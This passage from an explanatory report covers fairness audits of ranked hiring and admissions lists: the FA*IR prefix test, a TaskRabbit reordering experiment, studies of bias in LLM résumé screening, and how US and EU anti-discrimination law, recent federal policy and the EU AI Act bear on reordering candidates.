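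Reordering changed who was chosen first far more than who was among the four choices. For moving jobs, women's share of first choices rose by 17 percentage points, but their share of all four choices rose by only 5. An employer who hires one person would therefore notice a larger difference than one who interviews four.

A random order produced between half and two thirds of the gain in first choices. Much of the benefit therefore came from removing TaskRabbit's order, which put women low on the page. The rest came from placing women higher than a random order would.

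The effect also depended on the candidates. For moving jobs, reordering raised women's share of the four choices from 11.9% to 21.6% on the list where their records resembled the men's but all three women came last. On a list where the men had completed many more tasks, their share rose only from 16.5% to 18.4%. On the third list, women had strong records and already received over 40% of choices in TaskRabbit's order, so reordering made little difference. For event staffing, women's share fell slightly, from 49.2% to 46.9%.

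When Sühr and colleagues swapped the genders on the profiles, so that men were the minority, reordering helped the men too. Men's share of first choices for shopping jobs rose from 16.1% to 25.7%.

FA\*IR would probably have had a smaller effect, because two of these three lists pass its test. With the ten candidates as the pool, the whole-list p-value is 0.008 for the list with all the women at the bottom and 0.125 for the list with the strong female candidates. The remaining list has no prefix p-value below 0.29. At α = 0.1, hypergeometric minimums would move the women in the failing list from eighth, ninth and tenth place to sixth, eighth and tenth, while LinkedIn's rule puts them third, fifth and eighth.

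The participants were also not professional recruiters and made no real hires. The researchers chose lists that could be changed by reordering, so the results show what reordering can do in favourable cases.

### Lists made by language models

Many ranked lists of applicants now come from large language models that read résumés. An employer may know little about how such a model orders people, which makes testing its output more important.

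In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of résumés to nine models from 2024 and 2025. In some pairs, one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications plus one to three more. When the difference was a single qualification, GPT-5 picked the better candidate in 83% to 90% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 87% to 93%. Llama 3.3 70B did so in only 44% to 50%, mostly because it often declined to choose. When the difference was three qualifications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in at least 98% of cases. Newer models may do better, but the results show that a list can be balanced by group and still rank weaker candidates above stronger ones.

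Other pairs were equally qualified and differed only in signs of race and gender. When the researchers forced a choice, the models overall picked white men least often, though GPT-5 was close to even. Earlier studies had found bias against women and Black applicants. An auditor who expects that older pattern and runs a one-sided test for too few women would miss the newer one. A two-sided test, or a separate test with men as the protected group, could detect it.

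Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), who work for the freelance marketplace Malt, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*. They created 10,800 profiles of freelance software developers, matched each with 16 projects and asked the model to rate the chance of a hire on a ten-point scale. Gender and ethnicity had little effect on the average score, but the model gave the same signals of competence different weights depending on the group. A list could pass the prefix test despite such differences.

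Scores on the ten-point scale ranged only from 3 to 9, so many applicants must have tied. Something other than merit then decides their order, and the prefix test treats that order like any other. An auditor should find out how the software breaks ties, because sorting tied applicants by name or application date could make the list fail the test.

An auditor can look for the cause of a failure by changing only the signs of group membership on a résumé. Yashwant and colleagues automate this with language models that write the résumés and their variants. Their demonstration used 100 base candidates, five jobs and nine kinds of demographic change. Most measures stayed within tolerance, but the average change in rank was borderline, which the scores alone did not show. Unlike the prefix test, which needs only the list and the group labels, this test requires access to the ranking software.

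Such audits often omit uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 common measures of fairness in hiring tools and found that only one quantified probabilistic uncertainty. Studies reported 75% of their results without any estimate of variability. The whole-list p-value provides part of this missing information by giving how often chance alone would produce a result at least as bad.

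### Counting applicants under US employment law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of one of these characteristics. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. Once a worker shows that a particular practice causes the disparity, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the worker can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

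The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Smaller gaps can also count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger gaps may not count if they are based on small numbers.

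The employer interviews 30% of protected applicants and 70% of the others, a ratio of 43%, which is far below the four-fifths rule's limit of 80%. FA\*IR's repair leaves this ratio unchanged because the same ten people get interviews. To meet the rule for both groups, the employer would have to interview exactly five people from each. A random shuffle puts five from each group in the top ten only 34% of the time, so the rule would flag about two thirds of fair lists from this pool.

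Courts therefore also look at statistical significance. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court treated a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" as grounds for suspicion in large samples. The employer's three interviews are 1.7 standard deviations below the expected five, so this test alone wouldn't decide a case against the employer. Two standard deviations correspond to a one-sided p-value of about 2.3%, so a list that fails FA\*IR at α = 0.1 may fall well short of that standard.

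For a large employer, the two rules can disagree in the other direction. If a company interviews 2,250 of 5,000 protected applicants and 2,500 of 5,000 others, the ratio of the interview rates is 90%, but the gap between them is five standard deviations.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent yearly bias audit of many automated hiring tools. For tools that score people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. In the employer's pool, that is again 30% against 70%. The company must publish the ratios of these shares, but the law sets no pass mark. Because the calculation uses only the median, it would not detect that the top four applicants are all non-protected if the list is balanced overall.

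### Reordering a US hiring list

FA\*IR ranks some candidates higher because of their group membership. If the group is defined by race or sex, that is disparate treatment unless an exception applies. Title VII also contains a more specific ban, added in 1991. An employer selecting or referring applicants may not adjust scores, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. FA\*IR keeps the scores but alters the order they produce. Lawyers can still argue about whether a general software ranking counts as a test.

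The main exception is for voluntary affirmative action plans. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a plan that reserved half the places in a training programme for Black employees. The plan addressed severe under-representation, was temporary and didn't require the dismissal of white workers (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026). In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Court allowed a county to promote a woman who scored 73 in her interview over a man who scored 75. All the finalists were qualified, the job had been almost entirely male, and sex was one factor among several.

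A difference of two points resembles a typical FA\*IR swap, but the county's managers compared individuals, whereas FA\*IR applies a table automatically. A failed prefix test also doesn't establish the kind of marked imbalance in a traditionally segregated job that these cases involved.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, rescinded its affirmative action guidelines in 2026. According to Venable, the rescission does not affect *Weber*, though the agency is now likely to scrutinise programmes that consider race or sex, even to correct past disparities. The Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of majority groups don't need extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim. A non-protected applicant who loses an interview because a list was reordered can therefore sue on the same terms as anyone else.

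### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further on June 9, 2026, concluding that the EEOC's guidelines pressure employers into race-based decisions and act as a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". In the office's view, disparate-impact law should cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Employers could also justify practices more easily, because aptitude tests and similar procedures would count as job-related unless shown otherwise.

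The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for federal agencies, then removed the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* gives July 31 as the effective date and describes the practical impact on private employers as limited. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

The EEOC's copy of the Guidelines matters more to private employers. Constangy's *The Big Ten* describes the agency's plan to issue a final rule rescinding it, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. An employer should check whether the EEOC has published the final rule before citing the four-fifths rule as current federal guidance.

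Title VII still contains the disparate-impact provisions that Congress passed in 1991, and a Justice Department opinion doesn't bind courts. Workers can still bring their own claims, even if the EEOC won't. This is why DLA Piper's *US federal*, a set of legal updates, advises employers to keep monitoring adverse impact.

Monitoring may become harder, however, because an employer can't run the prefix test without group labels, and federal agencies are also cutting back on collecting group data. Federal contractors have until September 2026 to stop using the government's disability self-identification form. The EEOC plans to end its annual survey of workforces by race and sex, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

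### Race and income in US admissions

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina unlawful. The ruling applies the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which covers public universities, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers any institution that receives federal money. The Court described admissions as "zero-sum", because an advantage for some applicants comes at the expense of others. Universities may still consider what applicants write about how race affected their lives, as long as the universities judge each applicant's own experience or qualities.

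Moving applicants up a list because of race is very hard to defend after this ruling. Complexity Science Hub's hope that weighted draws could replace quotas here therefore seems too optimistic. The Court rejected racial quotas in 1978, and neither programme it struck down in 2023 used one. Giving each Black applicant twice the weight of a white applicant in a draw would be a direct racial preference, even if the number of Black applicants selected could vary.

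Harvard's committee received figures on the racial composition of the tentatively admitted class before it made the final cuts, and the Court cited this as evidence of racial balancing. An office that wants to test for racial disparities would be safer doing so after the round ends and keeping the results from the people who make decisions.

Neither the Equal Protection Clause nor Title VI treats income like race, so a university could in principle use FA\*IR to move low-income applicants up its ranking, as long as it isn't using income to hide selection by race. Lawyers disagree about how to tell when a policy does that. A federal appeals court upheld a Virginia high school's admissions policy that considered family income and reserved places for students from each middle school, although opponents argued that its purpose was to reduce the number of Asian American students. The Supreme Court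 declined to hear the case in 2024, and two justices dissented.

### What EU law allows

EU law also bans direct and indirect discrimination, but it explicitly lets member states adopt *positive action*, meaning specific advantages for people who face disadvantages. The EU treaties allow this for the under-represented sex in working life, and directives extend it to characteristics such as ethnic origin, disability and age. The EU Court of Justice has set limits on positive action in a series of sex discrimination cases.

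| Case | Rule before the Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | Equally qualified women automatically get priority | Unlawful |
| *Marschall* (1997) | The same priority, unless reasons specific to a man tip the balance | Lawful, with an objective assessment of each candidate |
| *Badeck* (2000) | Qualified women get a guaranteed share of interviews | Lawful |
| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | A sufficiently qualified woman gets the post over a better-qualified man | Unlawful |

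Suppose the employer hires the first six people on the list. FA\*IR's repair puts P2 in sixth place instead of N5, who scored six points higher, so N5 loses the job. If the scores measure qualifications, that conflicts with *Abrahamsson*. Even FA\*IR's rule for ties, which puts the protected candidate first, gives the kind of automatic priority that the Court rejected in *Kalanke*. A person would have to review each case and be free to depart from the table.

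*Badeck* gives a reordering method much more support if the list determines only who gets an interview. The Court accepted the interview rule because it gave qualified women an additional opportunity without determining who got the post. An employer would still need to check that national law permits the measure and that everyone the method moves up the list is qualified.

A prefix test can also serve as evidence of indirect discrimination. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice told national judges to consider whether statistics cover enough people and whether they reflect "purely fortuitous or short-term phenomena". A p-value is used for a similar check on chance, though the Court didn't set a threshold.

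The EU's AI Act also regulates the software itself. It classifies systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates or determine admission to education as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Employers and universities that use the systems must assign trained people to oversee them and tell applicants about the system. These requirements were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027.

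The Act doesn't prescribe FA\*IR, the four-fifths rule or any other numerical test. It permits the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place. An auditor in the EU could therefore obtain labels that data protection law would otherwise restrict. This permission doesn't override the limits on positive action, so reordering a list after a lawful audit by ethnicity can still be unlawful.

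### Where lawyers disagree

An audit does not change any applicant's chances, so by itself it gives nobody a reason to complain of unequal treatment. It is harder to say what an employer may do when a ranking fails the test. In the United States, much of the argument concerns *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black candidates scored high enough, and the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. To justify such a step, an employer needs a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and a significant statistical disparity alone is not enough.

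By that standard, a whole-list p-value of 4.0% wouldn't justify throwing out the employer's list, let alone moving three people up. The employer would also need evidence that its scoring wasn't job-related or that it had refused a better alternative.

Legal scholars disagree about what *Ricci* means for software. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that correcting an algorithm's results after the fact could raise the same problem as New Haven's decision, so designers should build in fairness from the start. Pauline Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that the ruling still allows employers to audit a system and change it for future applicants. The Court said that, before using a test, employers may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. Kim's reading fits that passage well and supports testing software on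 past lists before it ranks new applicants.

The National Women's Law Center, quoted in HR Dive, accuses the EEOC of deterring employers from lawful efforts to make workplaces fair. Randi Hyatt, a lawyer for employers, advises them to keep lawful equal-opportunity programmes but not to use protected characteristics as selection criteria. An employer following her advice could audit a ranking and then review the scoring, but could not use FA\*IR to reorder candidates by race or sex.
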